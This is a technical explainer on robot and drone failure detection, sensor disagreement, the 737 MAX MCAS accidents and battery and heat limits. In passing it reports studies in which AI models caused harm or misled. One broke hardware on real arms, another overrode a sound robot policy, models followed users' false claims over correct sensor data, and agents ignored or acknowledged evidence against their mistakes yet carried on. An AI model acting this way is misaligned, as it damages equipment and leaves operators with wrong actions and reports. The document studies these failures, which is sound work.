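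If half of all failed attempts left the scene beyond repair, the 0.91 in the worked example would drop to about 0.51. The proportion of one half comes from a single simulated test, so 0.51 is not a prediction for Thea. But it is lower than the 0.68 that came from replacing Thea's evaluator with the best judge in *FailBench*, so the assumption about retries matters at least as much as the evaluator's accuracy.

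Retries also take time and battery charge. In the worked example, the robot makes about 1.32 attempts per step, so a five-step task takes 6.6 attempts instead of five. A needless retry can also undo a success, since a robot wrongly told that it missed a cup may open its gripper and drop it. Thea's evaluator did not mistake any success for a failure in its test. Some failures do damage that a retry can't repair, as when Astra broke hardware on real arms. Software tests can run repeatedly with no physical effect, so programmers seldom have to consider whether another attempt is worth making.

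### Detectors trained on normal operation

An evaluator that relies on a large model is too slow to monitor a drone in flight. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) divides the work between a fast detector and a slow reasoner. Its models are now old, but the design is still a useful reference.

The fast part converts each observation into a text description and then into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. It compares the new embedding with stored ones from normal flights and gives a high anomaly score when even the closest match is poor. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores that normal observations get when compared with one another. This runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. A language model with 110 million parameters was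 enough, and with sufficiently varied normal examples it detected anomalies in text-based scenarios more accurately than GPT-4 did by reasoning.

That threshold produces about one false alarm per 20 normal observations. At 20 observations a second, this would average one false alarm a second, though they would come in bursts because consecutive images are similar. These false alarms are tolerable because each one starts the slow reasoner rather than ending the flight. The slow reasoner decides whether the anomaly is dangerous while the controller keeps a route open to each prepared fallback. In scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

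In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the full system always reached the landing place the reasoner had chosen. A planner that ignored the reasoner's delay reached it in 23% of them. The simulation assumed the reasoner would answer within 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average when Sinha and colleagues timed it from the drone's computer.

This kind of detector recognises unusual surroundings, so it can miss a failed action such as a gripper closing on air, which may look entirely normal. Newer detectors for VLAs therefore use signals from inside the policy. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the VLA's internal features, using both successful and failed runs, and outputs a single score for the likelihood of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs. It measures how far the features lie from familiar ones and whether successive plans match. A VLA plans a short sequence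 of movements and replans before the sequence ends, so if the overlapping parts repeatedly differ, the run is probably failing.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler signal: the fraction of the task that remains. A linear formula, fitted only to successful runs, estimates this fraction from the VLA's internal activations. While the robot works, the detector compares the estimate with the fraction remaining at that time in an average successful run, and raises an alarm if the robot is too far behind. Each check takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for a vision-language model that estimates progress from images.

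With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught 19% of simulated failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. A version of SAFE trained on 300 failed runs caught 37% and 72% at the same points. On a real arm, the probe's AUROC for telling failed moments from sound ones was 0.78 overall, but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the VLA's activations.

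### What a false alarm costs

A threshold set for 5% false alarms may produce a different rate in use. Developers usually choose the threshold with conformal prediction, which picks it from sample runs so that only a set share of successful runs would cross it. This guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the samples. Detectors like SAFE lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting or reworded instructions. *SAFECAST* (2026) recovers some of that loss by training on such variations.

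Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set several failure detectors to a target false-alarm rate of 5% and ran them on new episodes. A simple detector that tracked whether the arm was still moving had a false-alarm rate of about 7%, while one modelled on SAFE had a rate of 26.5%. They also found that if every alarm made the robot stop, reset the scene and start again, it could tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, even with a detector that recognised every failure at the first instant.

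The limit is so low because the two VLAs failed in only 11% to 14% of episodes, and a reset cost ten times as much as a typical successful episode. Without the detector, a failing run would time out and need a reset anyway, so stopping it early saved at most about 0.23 of a reset. Interrupting a good run cost about 1.2 resets, including the new attempt. On these two VLAs, none of the detectors showed a benefit over never intervening. Using the recovery script instead of a full reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but that still did not establish a benefit. With a weakened policy that failed more often, the SAFE-style detector lowered costs in three of six tests.

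This calculation leaves out damage. All the failures were timeouts in a simulator, where a failing robot does no harm by continuing, but an alarm that prevents a real collision is worth far more than the time it saves. The timeouts also made some detectors look better than they were. Every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a detector that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the movement-tracking detector fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

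### Overruling a policy that was right

A language model that supervises a VLA is also a failure detector, and replacing a sound movement amounts to a false alarm. Berman and colleagues measured how often this happened. Their VLA, MolmoAct, proposed each movement as seven numbers, and the language model could accept, edit or replace them. A movement counted as followed only if the language model left all seven numbers unchanged.

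On the 40 familiar tasks, the MolmoAct policy's proposals were generally sound. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 followed them most often, and their results suffered less than those of Mythos Preview, which overrode the policy too readily. A high rate of agreement could also mean that a model defers to everything, so Berman and colleagues measured agreement on the three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4 still followed the policy fairly closely. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 deferred much less, which suggests they could recognise that it was failing, but they seldom managed to correct it.

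Astra's large gains on RoboLab suggest that newer models correct policies better. But the policy there failed 64% of the time on its own, so there were many chances to help. If a policy rarely fails, most interventions would disrupt attempts that were already going to succeed. A model should therefore be more willing to overrule a policy that often fails at the task. It can't learn that failure rate from the images of a single attempt, so the harness would have to supply a record of earlier attempts.

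## How can a robot tell when its sensors are wrong?

A robot can check a sensor reading by comparing it with a predicted reading or with another sensor's reading. If the two differ by more than their normal errors allow, something is probably wrong, but the robot can't tell from the difference alone which one is at fault. It can't check either against the true value, because it only knows the world through its sensors.

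### Agreement among answers and among instruments

Developers often check a chatbot by asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This removes random errors, which vary from one sample to the next, but not mistakes the model learned in training, because every sample comes from the same model. Even different models can share an error, as the 13 judges in *FailBench* did when they leaned towards "success" on ambiguous images.

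Agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if they measure by different means, because they can then fail for unrelated reasons. A drone can measure its height with a barometer, which senses air pressure, or with a satellite receiver, which times radio signals. A gust of wind can disturb the barometer but not the radio signals, and radio interference doesn't affect air pressure. The same gust would disturb two barometers mounted side by side, so they could agree on a wrong height.

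Different sensors also detect different things. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), force readings showed why a robot's grasp had failed, but camera frames did not. For example, an object starting to slip causes a sudden change in force. A second camera might have matched the first and still missed the slip.

### Predicting a reading before it arrives

State estimation combines imperfect measurements into one best estimate of quantities such as the robot's position, velocity and tilt. Drones commonly use a Kalman filter for this. The filter in PX4, an open-source autopilot, tracks 24 numbers, including the wind and the biases of some of the drone's sensors.

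The filter repeatedly predicts the drone's position and then corrects it. The prediction uses data from the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation at least 100 times a second. Small errors add up, so the prediction becomes less certain with time. When a satellite position arrives, the filter subtracts the predicted position from it to get the residual, also called the innovation. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the satellite position.

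How far the filter moves its estimate depends on the expected errors. Suppose the prediction has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1.5 m and the satellite position has one of 2 m. The filter moves the estimate by 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36 of the residual. If the satellite position is 6 m north of the prediction, the estimate moves 2.16 m north. If both error figures are right, the new estimate has a typical error of 1.2 m, smaller than either source's. The same residual can also correct quantities that the receiver doesn't measure, such as a gyroscope's bias, as *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. This works because the filter tracks how errors in different quantities are related.

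### The innovation test

Before using a measurement, the filter checks whether the residual is plausible. If the two errors are independent, the residual has an expected spread of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 m. The test divides the residual by this spread and squares the result, so a 6 m residual gives (6 / 2.5)² = 5.76. With a working sensor, 95% of results fall below 3.84 and 99% fall below 6.63. The filter would therefore reject this measurement at the 95% threshold but accept it at the 99% threshold.

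The table shows the trade-off for a receiver that reports five positions a second. The last column gives the chance of rejecting the first reading after a fault shifts the reported position by 6 m.

| Threshold | Largest residual accepted | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching the 6 m jump at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.9 m | 4 seconds | 67% |
| 99% | 6.4 m | 20 seconds | 43% |
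| 3 standard deviations | 7.5 m | 74 seconds | 27% |
| 5 standard deviations | 12.5 m | 4 days | 0.5% |

These are calculated values that assume independent, normally distributed errors in one direction. Each false alarm makes the filter discard a good measurement, and if that happens often, the position estimate drifts. A wide threshold avoids this but lets larger faults through.

The test also depends on the error values engineers enter into the filter. If they had entered 1 m for the satellite error instead of 2 m, the same residual would score 11.1, well above the 99% threshold. Strong vibration can cause a related problem by corrupting the IMU data used for the prediction. PX4's developers advise improving vibration damping first. A user can also double the threshold for the main height sensor, but this makes the filter more sensitive to errors in air pressure and vertical velocity.

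Both autopilots report a test ratio for each type of measurement, scaled so that 1 is the limit. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, ratios are typically below 0.3 in flight with good sensors, and the filter rejects a measurement whose ratio is above 1.

### Why slow drift passes the test

A sudden jump produces a large residual, but a slow drift may never do so, because each accepted reading pulls the estimate along with it. Suppose the receiver's error grows by 10 cm with every reading and the filter corrects by 36% of the residual each time. The drift then adds only about 0.28 m to the residual, because 36% of 0.28 m is 10 cm, which lets the estimate keep up with the drift. This is far below the 4.9 m limit of the strictest threshold in the table. After 100 readings, or 20 seconds, the receiver is 10 m off and the estimate is 9.8 m off.

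Averaging the residuals helps because it cancels out random errors but not the drift. In this example, however, the average would typically need about 310 readings to cross the 95% threshold. That takes just over a minute, by which time the position is 31 m wrong. A real filter has more measurements to compare, so it could catch this drift sooner if the receiver's separate velocity reading stayed correct or if a camera tracked the ground.

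*UAV-SEAD* (2026), a collection of drone flight data with sensor anomalies, cites earlier work that names drift and stuck sensors as particularly difficult faults. A stuck sensor keeps reporting the same value, which looks right while the drone hovers. According to *TGTV* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in drone flight data, the vast majority of flight faults develop over time.

A robot can detect sensor drift most easily when the correct reading is already known. Before PX4 starts using satellite positions, it can check that they drift by less than 0.1 m a second while the drone stands still. A wheeled robot could check its gyroscope the same way whenever it is parked.

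### What two autopilots do about a disagreement

When a measurement fails the test, both autopilots first ignore it and continue with their other data. If the disagreement lasts, the estimate may be wrong rather than the sensor. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes how the filter resets to the satellite position and velocity after rejecting satellite data for about seven seconds. If PX4's active height source is a rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground, PX4 resets its height estimate to match the rangefinder after five seconds of inconsistent readings. If other height sources are active, PX4 declares the rangefinder faulty and continues with those.

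Resetting a drone's position estimate to match a sensor corrects drift, but is dangerous if the sensor is wrong. PX4 therefore offers two modes for satellite data. The default mode treats the satellite signal as generally reliable and resets to it when no other source of position is available. If an operator switches on a faulty satellite source in mid-flight, the drone adopts the false position, which PX4's developers call "potentially dangerous". Dead-reckoning mode avoids resets while another source of position or velocity is available, and labels satellite data as faulty when it differs too much from the drone's estimate. Neither mode can detect a false position at start-up, because the drone has no earlier estimate to compare it with.

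PX4 can also run several filters at once, each using a different combination of IMU and compass. With two IMUs and two compasses, it runs four filters and selects the one whose data is most consistent. By default, it runs only one filter and chooses the sensors beforehand. This protects against a sensor that stops sending data, but not against one that sends wrong data.

If the estimate becomes unreliable, the autopilot changes what the drone does. ArduPilot's failsafe for multicopters monitors a number between 0 and 1 for each of compass, position and velocity. A higher number means less confidence. If any two exceed a set threshold for one second, a drone in an autonomous mode lands by default. A threshold of 0.6 can trigger a landing during aggressive manoeuvres, while one near 1 lets a drone with a bad compass fly further before it lands. In one logged incident, radio interference, probably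 from a nearby tower, corrupted a drone's satellite position and velocity. The numbers for both rose above the threshold of 0.8, and the drone switched to landing.

Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and descend on the spot. According to the aeroplane version of ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the autopilot takes no failsafe action in fixed-wing flight and falls back to a simpler method of estimating the aircraft's attitude.

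PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a failsafe sequence for autonomous multicopters, in which the drone's response depends on which position data it still has. The drone returns home if it has a valid global position and a home position. Otherwise, it lands using its local position estimate, or descends if it has no position estimate. The sequence starts when the drone has gone too long without data that limits its drift, or when the filter's error estimate grows too large. A slow drift that passes the innovation test may meet neither condition.

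### One sensor and a strong actuator

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show the danger of letting an automatic system make strong control inputs based on one sensor. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when that angle measured too high, but it used only one sensor per flight.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, records that the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right one during the take-off run. The flight recorder stored both values, but the cockpit did not show the difference. Boeing had meant every aircraft to have a warning for such a disagreement, but the installed software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing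 knew of the error, judged that it did not affect flight safety and scheduled a correction for the next software update.

After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS acted on the false reading. Each activation could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5°, compared with 0.6° in the original design. Two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit of 4.2°. The pilots could counter with a trim switch, but this also reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds later. On the aircraft's previous flight, MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes 40 seconds before the crew switched off the electric trim, and they landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 did not identify the cause, and all 189 people on board died, according to the Australian transport safety agency ATSB.

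KNKT also examined why the design had passed certification. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it reasoned that pilots could counter it with the control column. The acceptable rate is one failure per 100,000 flight hours for "major" failures and one per 10 million for the more serious "hazardous" category. KNKT estimated that one of these sensors failed about once in a million hours, which met the standard for "major" but not for "hazardous". The committee concluded that Boeing had underestimated the effect of repeated activations, and that a system with such consequences should not have depended on one sensor.

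In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a faulty left sensor activated MCAS four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau blamed Boeing alone in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The American and French agencies did not dispute Boeing's role but considered the crew's response a critical contributing factor.

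A robot's harness should require better evidence for commands that can do more harm, following the same principle as the "hazardous" category. A single camera may be enough for a wheeled robot to move slowly towards a shelf, but an arm that presses hard on an object should also have a force sensor to confirm contact.

### Two sensors, three sensors and shared causes

With two sensors, a system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is wrong. It can still stop any automatic action that depends on them. This works for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off when they disagree. A hovering drone always needs an estimate of its tilt, so it needs a way to choose which reading to use.

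When two sensors disagree, a third can break the tie. If three sensors read 5°, 5.5° and 26°, the median is 5.5°, so the faulty reading doesn't pull the result away from the other two. PX4 uses the median to isolate a bad IMU faster when it has at least three. A good prediction can also break a tie between two sensors, since the reading closer to it is more likely to be right.

Voting is much less reliable when sensors fail together. If each of three sensors has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail on about three flights in a million, and the vote fails with them. If 5% of each sensor's failures instead come from a cause that affects all three, the vote fails on about 53 flights in a million, nearly 18 times as often. Almost all of those failures come from the shared cause, which adding more sensors of the same kind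 would not remove.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out that redundant parts can share software, communication links, calibration or power. PX4 can compare two satellite receivers and by default reports when their positions differ by more than 5 m horizontally or 10 m vertically. In flight the difference must last two seconds, and the default response is only a warning. This check can catch a fault in one receiver, but it would miss a false signal that shifts both by the same amount. Comparing the satellite position with the ground movement seen by a downward-facing camera would be a better test, because radio interference does not affect the camera.

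Sensors can also disagree even when they all work. As a drone flies up a slope at a constant height above the ground, its barometer shows it rising while its rangefinder reading stays the same. PX4's filter may then reject the rangefinder, although the mistake is the assumption that the ground is flat. Similarly, a wheeled robot's laser scan may differ from its stored map because someone has moved a table.

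### What a language model adds, and what it can spoil

A language model can add knowledge about the surroundings that the filter lacks. It might recognise from a camera image that a drone has just passed over a roof, which would explain why the rangefinder and barometer disagree. It could also suggest a movement that helps show which sensor is wrong. PX4 can detect that something is blocking the rangefinder only when the drone isn't moving horizontally, and it needs vertical movement of at least 0.5 m a second before it accepts a rejected rangefinder again. It can estimate compass biases only while the drone rotates. An agent could request the vertical movement or the rotation if there is enough room.

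The available tests mostly measure whether a model notices a conflict and gives each source the right weight, and many of the results are poor. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four models sensor data that contradicted a user's statement, such as smartwatch motion data that indicated walking when the user claimed to be sitting at a desk. The sensor data was always right, but on the activity-recognition tasks the models followed the user in 88.8% to 100% of cases, and the larger models were no better.

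The format of the data explains part of this. The models received figures few people could interpret, such as an average acceleration of 0.2801, and the bias weakened when the sensor data was easier to understand. Zhang, Qin and Chen also adjusted the models' internal processing to reduce the influence of the user's claim. This raised accuracy on activity recognition from at most 1.6% to between 21.9% and 27.5%, about the same as guessing among the four possible answers. The adjustment still worked better than translating the readings into words. A robot harness would do better to have a conventional classifier interpret the motion data and pass its conclusion to the model.

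Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, tested conflicts between robots and fixed sensors. In each of 350 simulated scenarios, a model receives reports one at a time, each with a source, a confidence and a time, and decides after each report whether a piece of equipment is faulty. The third report usually tests the model's belief, for instance by contradicting an earlier one. After that report, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell to between 20% and 25% with three of the input formats. It recovered to between 62% and 81% after the fourth report, but a robot may already have acted by then. Testing only the final answer would have missed most of the errors.

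With the best format, the same model was right 83.1% of the time across all steps. A simple formula that weighted each report by the reliability of its source reached 85.6%. The comparison favours the formula somewhat, because the benchmark's rules use source reliability to define the right answer. The model did better than the formula on a finer measure that compared full probabilities. When Bezerra and Yamazaki removed information about the sources and their reliability, the model's accuracy rose by 20 points on the scenarios designed to test reliability, although the finer measure fell slightly. The model apparently made poor use of that information.

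Both studies used small or medium-sized open models, and frontier models may do better. However, an agent that notices a conflict also has to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which software agents went wrong. In 68 of those runs (72%), the agent's record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the problem became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19.

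A fluent explanation can make this worse by hiding the conflict from the operator. *TGTV* criticises recent systems that use language models to explain drone anomalies for putting the explanation before the evidence. A model's confidence is also an unreliable warning. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, the models' willingness to name a cause depended on the order of the options, not on whether the images could reveal the cause. The models tended to decline when the option to decline was listed last and to name a cause when it was listed first.

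Developers can at least test whether a model recognizes when its inputs conflict. *Tri-PvP* (2026) tests models with conflicting images, sound and text. A model gets credit for reporting a conflict only if it acknowledges the disagreement without confidently dismissing one source. Training may also help. *CLASH* (2025) found that models had serious gaps in detecting contradictions between images and text, but that training on such examples was effective.

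The filter and the voting logic should keep running outside the model. The harness can give the model the fused estimate, the test ratios and a list of rejected sensors, so that the model's input shows any conflict. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) proposes treating the model's contributions much like readings from an unreliable sensor. The system can weight them by past performance, verify them before acting, or stop using the model. For example, if the model attributes a height conflict to a roof, the drone can keep a safe height until it has passed the building and then check whether the two sensors agree again.

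## What does a bounded operating range mean for battery, heat and motors?

Homeostatic control acts to bring internal variables back into their operating ranges, much as sweating and shivering keep body temperature steady. In a robot, the variables might be battery charge, motor temperature and the strain on a joint. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, sets out a general version of the mathematics. (Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state.)

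The internal variables at time *t* form a list, *v*ₜ, and each has a preferred range. A cost, *c*(*v*ₜ), grows as variables leave their ranges, and engineers can give some variables more weight than others. The robot's reward at each step is:

*r*ₜ = task reward − λ × *c*(*v*ₜ)

The number λ sets how much weight the internal variables get relative to the task. Their readings have to influence what the robot does next, so a battery gauge that only the operator sees is not enough.

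Engineers can use this reward formula to train a policy, or have the harness use it to score the plans a language model proposes. The language model does not calculate the reward as it works.

### Several limited goals instead of one unlimited goal

Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that ranges like these make an agent safer. An agent that maximises a single quantity always gains from more of it, so it has a reason to go to extremes. For example, a delivery robot would run its battery flat if it maximised deliveries, or never leave its dock if it maximised charge.

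Pihlakas instead gives each goal a target and a penalty equal to the square of the distance from that target, in either direction. One deviation of three units carries a penalty of 9, while three deviations of one unit each carry a total penalty of 3. The agent therefore usually does best by working on the goal furthest from its target. Doing very well on one goal can't make up for neglecting another, just as eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

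An agent with bounded goals can also finish a task. If asked for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then rests, provided its other goals are close to their targets. Pihlakas would also bound safety goals, because an agent with an unlimited one might use all its resources checking that it had done no harm. He expects agents with bounded goals to accept new targets and interruptions more readily, but concedes that the details still need work and practical tests.

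Timing is another open problem. An agent that tried to keep food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment would spend its time running between them. A robot could waste time in the same way by returning to its dock whenever its charge fell slightly. Engineers usually address this with two thresholds, so the robot might start charging at 30% and stay docked until it reaches 90%.

### When leaving the range still pays

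Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the penalty "may ensure that task success cannot compensate for" severe internal instability. The formula alone does not ensure this. Suppose λ is 1 and a task would push a motor's temperature three units above its range for one step. The squared deviation is 9, so a task reward of 10 leaves a net gain of 1, and the robot scores higher by overheating the motor than by skipping the task. Raising λ to 2 turns the gain into a loss of 8, but a task reward of 20 would again leave a net gain, this time of 2.

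If engineers know the largest possible task reward, they can set λ high enough to rule out large deviations. Small deviations still raise the net reward, because a squared penalty is almost flat near the edge of the range. Suppose every unit beyond the range adds 6 to the task reward. A deviation of *d* units then adds 6*d* − λ*d*² to the net reward, which is highest at *d* = 3/λ. The best choice is to go three units over when λ is 1, and still 0.3 units over when λ is 10.

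Battery charge can't fall below zero, so if the target range starts at 20%, the charge can never be more than 20 points below it. The formula therefore gives an empty battery the same penalty whether the drone is parked or 50 m in the air. A large enough reward can outweigh that penalty, so a limit that must always hold has to be enforced outside the reward.

### What is different about physical variables

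A coding agent also has internal variables, such as how full its context window is. The window fills only when something adds text, the harness can count the text exactly, and summarising the conversation frees space at almost any time. Battery charge has none of these properties. It falls even while a drone hovers and waits for the model. Calls averaged about 40 seconds in the Galbot Team's test of GPT-6 Astra. A drone that draws 160 W while hovering would use 1.8 watt-hours (Wh) during a 40-second call, or 2.2% of an 80 Wh battery.

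The robot also has to estimate its charge. Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters*, tested two ways of doing this on NASA drones with eight rotors. They explain that a battery's charge is harder to estimate than the fuel in a tank because a battery's capacity, unlike a tank's, shrinks with age, and its voltage falls as it empties. Since power is voltage multiplied by current, the battery then has to supply more current for the same power, whereas an engine burns about the same amount of fuel.

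As a battery's voltage falls, a drone must draw more current to get the same power. At the voltages suggested in PX4's *Battery Estimation Tuning (Power Setup)*, a full six-cell lithium-polymer battery gives 24.3 V, so a drone that needs 160 W draws 6.6 amps (A). At the recommended minimum in flight, 21 V, it draws 7.6 A, or 16% more. Once a battery has used about 90% of its available charge, its voltage starts to drop steeply. Hogge and colleagues call this the knee point and advise landing before it.

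Voltage also sags whenever the motors draw more current, because some voltage is lost across the battery's internal resistance. In *Battery State Estimation Not Working*, a PX4 user describes a charge estimate that fell from over 90% to under 10% within seconds of full throttle, though the measured voltage fell only from 4.0 to 3.87 V per cell. On a straight scale from 3.5 V (empty) to 4.05 V (full), that sag would lower the estimate from 91% to 67%. The settings presumably caused the rest of the drop, but the sag alone could trigger a false alarm.

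PX4 can correct for sag by adding back the voltage lost to internal resistance. It can also measure the current and add up the charge that has left the battery. This gives a smooth estimate, but it can't show how full the battery was at the start. PX4 therefore combines the two methods and gives voltage more weight as the battery empties, so that a wrong capacity setting does not lead to over-discharge.

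Cold weather causes further errors. Hogge and colleagues fitted their battery models in a laboratory at room temperature, and on days below about 21°C the models tended to overestimate the voltage. Across their flights, the estimates of remaining energy were accurate to within 10 to 15 percentage points, but the largest error exceeded 30 points when they allowed deeper discharges.

The usable charge also depends on the load, because a battery under a heavy load reaches its minimum voltage sooner (Texas Instruments, 2025). A battery that could power a gentle flight home might therefore fail during a steep climb.

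### When must the drone turn back?

Suppose a drone with an 80 Wh battery uses 160 W in flight and travels at 10 m/s relative to the air. It is 3 km from home and should land with 16 Wh in reserve. The charge at which it must turn back is:

(*P* × *d* / (*v* − *w*) + *R*) / *C*

Here *P* is power, *d* is the distance home, *v* is airspeed, *w* is the headwind, *R* is the reserve and *C* is the battery's capacity. In still air, the flight home takes 300 seconds and uses 13.3 Wh. Adding the reserve gives 29.3 Wh, or 37% of the battery. A headwind of 5 m/s halves the drone's speed over the ground, so the flight home uses 26.7 Wh and the drone must turn back with 53% of its battery left.

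The last column shows what happens if the drone always turns back at 30%.

| Headwind | Energy to get home | Charge needed, with reserve | Result of a fixed 30% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 13.3 Wh | 37% | Home with 10.7 Wh left |
| 3 m/s | 19.0 Wh | 44% | Home with 5.0 Wh left |
| 5 m/s | 26.7 Wh | 53% | Battery empty 300 m short |
| 7 m/s | 44.4 Wh | 76% | Battery empty 1,380 m short |
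| 8 m/s | 66.7 Wh | 103% | Battery empty 1,920 m short |

These calculations assume constant power and leave out climbing, landing and gusts. They also treat all 80 Wh as usable, which is generous given the knee point.

In the 5 m/s headwind, the drone needs 33% of its charge to get home even if it uses up the whole reserve, so a 30% trigger comes too late. The operating range has to change during the flight because the lowest safe charge rises with headwind and distance from home. Energy use on the outward flight is also a poor guide to the return. With the same wind behind it, the drone would have used only 8.9 Wh to fly the 3 km out, a third of what it needs to get back.

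An older battery raises the threshold further. If the capacity has fallen by a fifth, to 64 Wh, the drone must turn back at 46% charge in still air and 67% in the 5 m/s headwind. The reserve must also cover errors in the charge estimate. An overestimate of 15 percentage points, the upper end of what Hogge and colleagues usually found, is 12 Wh on the original battery, or three-quarters of the reserve.

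### Low-battery stages in two autopilots

Autopilots usually respond to a low battery in stages. The table compares PX4's recommended setting with the one that ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* suggests.

| | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Estimated charge, or remaining flight time | Low voltage for 10 seconds, or low remaining capacity |
| First stage | Warn | Return to the launch point |
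| Second stage | Return | Land |
| Third stage | Land immediately | None |
| Effect of distance from home | Earlier return when far away | None |

PX4's distance-aware return comes closest to the calculation above. It compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, including climb, descent, landing and a safety margin. Once the return starts, PX4 does not cancel it if the estimate improves.

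However, this protection can be missing without any warning. PX4 can calculate the remaining flight time from its own measurements only if the battery's capacity is set, and that setting is blank by default. The distance-aware return also never triggers if the drone has no valid home position.

In those cases, only the fixed charge levels protect the drone. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* lists defaults of 15% for a low battery, 7% for critical and 5% for an emergency. In the example, a 7% charge would last 126 seconds, enough to fly 1,260 m in still air or 630 m into the 5 m/s headwind. Levels this low work only if the drone stays close to home or something else sends it back earlier.

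The drone company DroneUp uses a higher fixed level and starts the return at 30%. It lists cold weather, battery degradation and excessive load among the possible causes of a low battery, and all three also reduce how far the drone can fly on the remaining 30%. Freefly's *Flight Part 3* describes a compromise in which a drone returns at 15–17% if it is more than 200 m away and at 10% if it is closer. Landing can also be risky, since according to *low battery warnings*, a guide for a drone club, the club's drones try to land at 10% even over water.

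ArduPilot's default limit is 10.5 V, or 3.5 V per cell for a three-cell battery. The 10-second delay stops a brief sag from triggering a return. Users can also correct the voltage for sag, which keeps the trigger steadier as the load changes, but the actual voltage can then fall too low before the failsafe triggers. In *BATT_FS_VOLTSRC Parameter Value*, a discussion among ArduPilot users, one user had a three-cell battery that must not fall below 7.5 V even under load, and considered a corrected limit 0.3 V above that. The battery's internal resistance was 170 milliohms, so any current above about 1.8 A would pull the actual voltage below 7.5 V before the corrected voltage reached the limit. At the 5 milliohms per cell that PX4 gives as typical, the 0.3 V margin would be enough for currents up to 20 A.

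None of these stages needs the language model. The model can still supply information the autopilot may lack, such as a forecast of stronger wind or a note that this battery did badly on its last flight. A sensible harness would let the model start the return earlier but never delay it.

### Motor heat arrives late

Some robots overheat long before their batteries run out. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree Go2 robot dog walk at 1 m/s with a 5 kg load. With an ordinary trained policy, a motor overheated and shut the robot down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With a policy trained to limit heat, the robot walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery ran out.

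A motor's present temperature is a poor warning of overheating because it lags behind the load. For example, a motor in a 26°C room might carry a load that would eventually heat it to 106°C, with a time constant of 10 minutes (the time it takes to cover about 63% of the rise). The motor would reach only 34°C after one minute and 80°C after about 11 minutes. A controller that waited for 80°C would then have to cool a hot motor, even though the load was too high from the start.

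The delay also makes it hard to train a policy on motor temperature. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, mainly from consequences that soon follow an action, but motors take far longer to heat up. Ségas and colleagues based the reward on the temperature each motor would eventually reach under its current load, and penalised the highest predicted temperatures. These predictions change within a stride, so the policy learned to reduce the load on the hottest motors and spread it across the others.

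Spreading the load across motors reduces the total heat because the heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of its torque, or turning force. If two identical motors share a torque equally, each produces a quarter of the heat that one motor would produce alone, so together they produce half.

The policy never receives a temperature reading, so it can't respond to a hot day or a damaged motor. In the walking test, the hottest motor stayed 14°C below its shutdown threshold in a room at 26°C. In a simple thermal model, each extra degree in the room adds a degree to the motor, so the margin would be gone at a room temperature of about 40°C. The robot still needs a temperature sensor and a cutoff.

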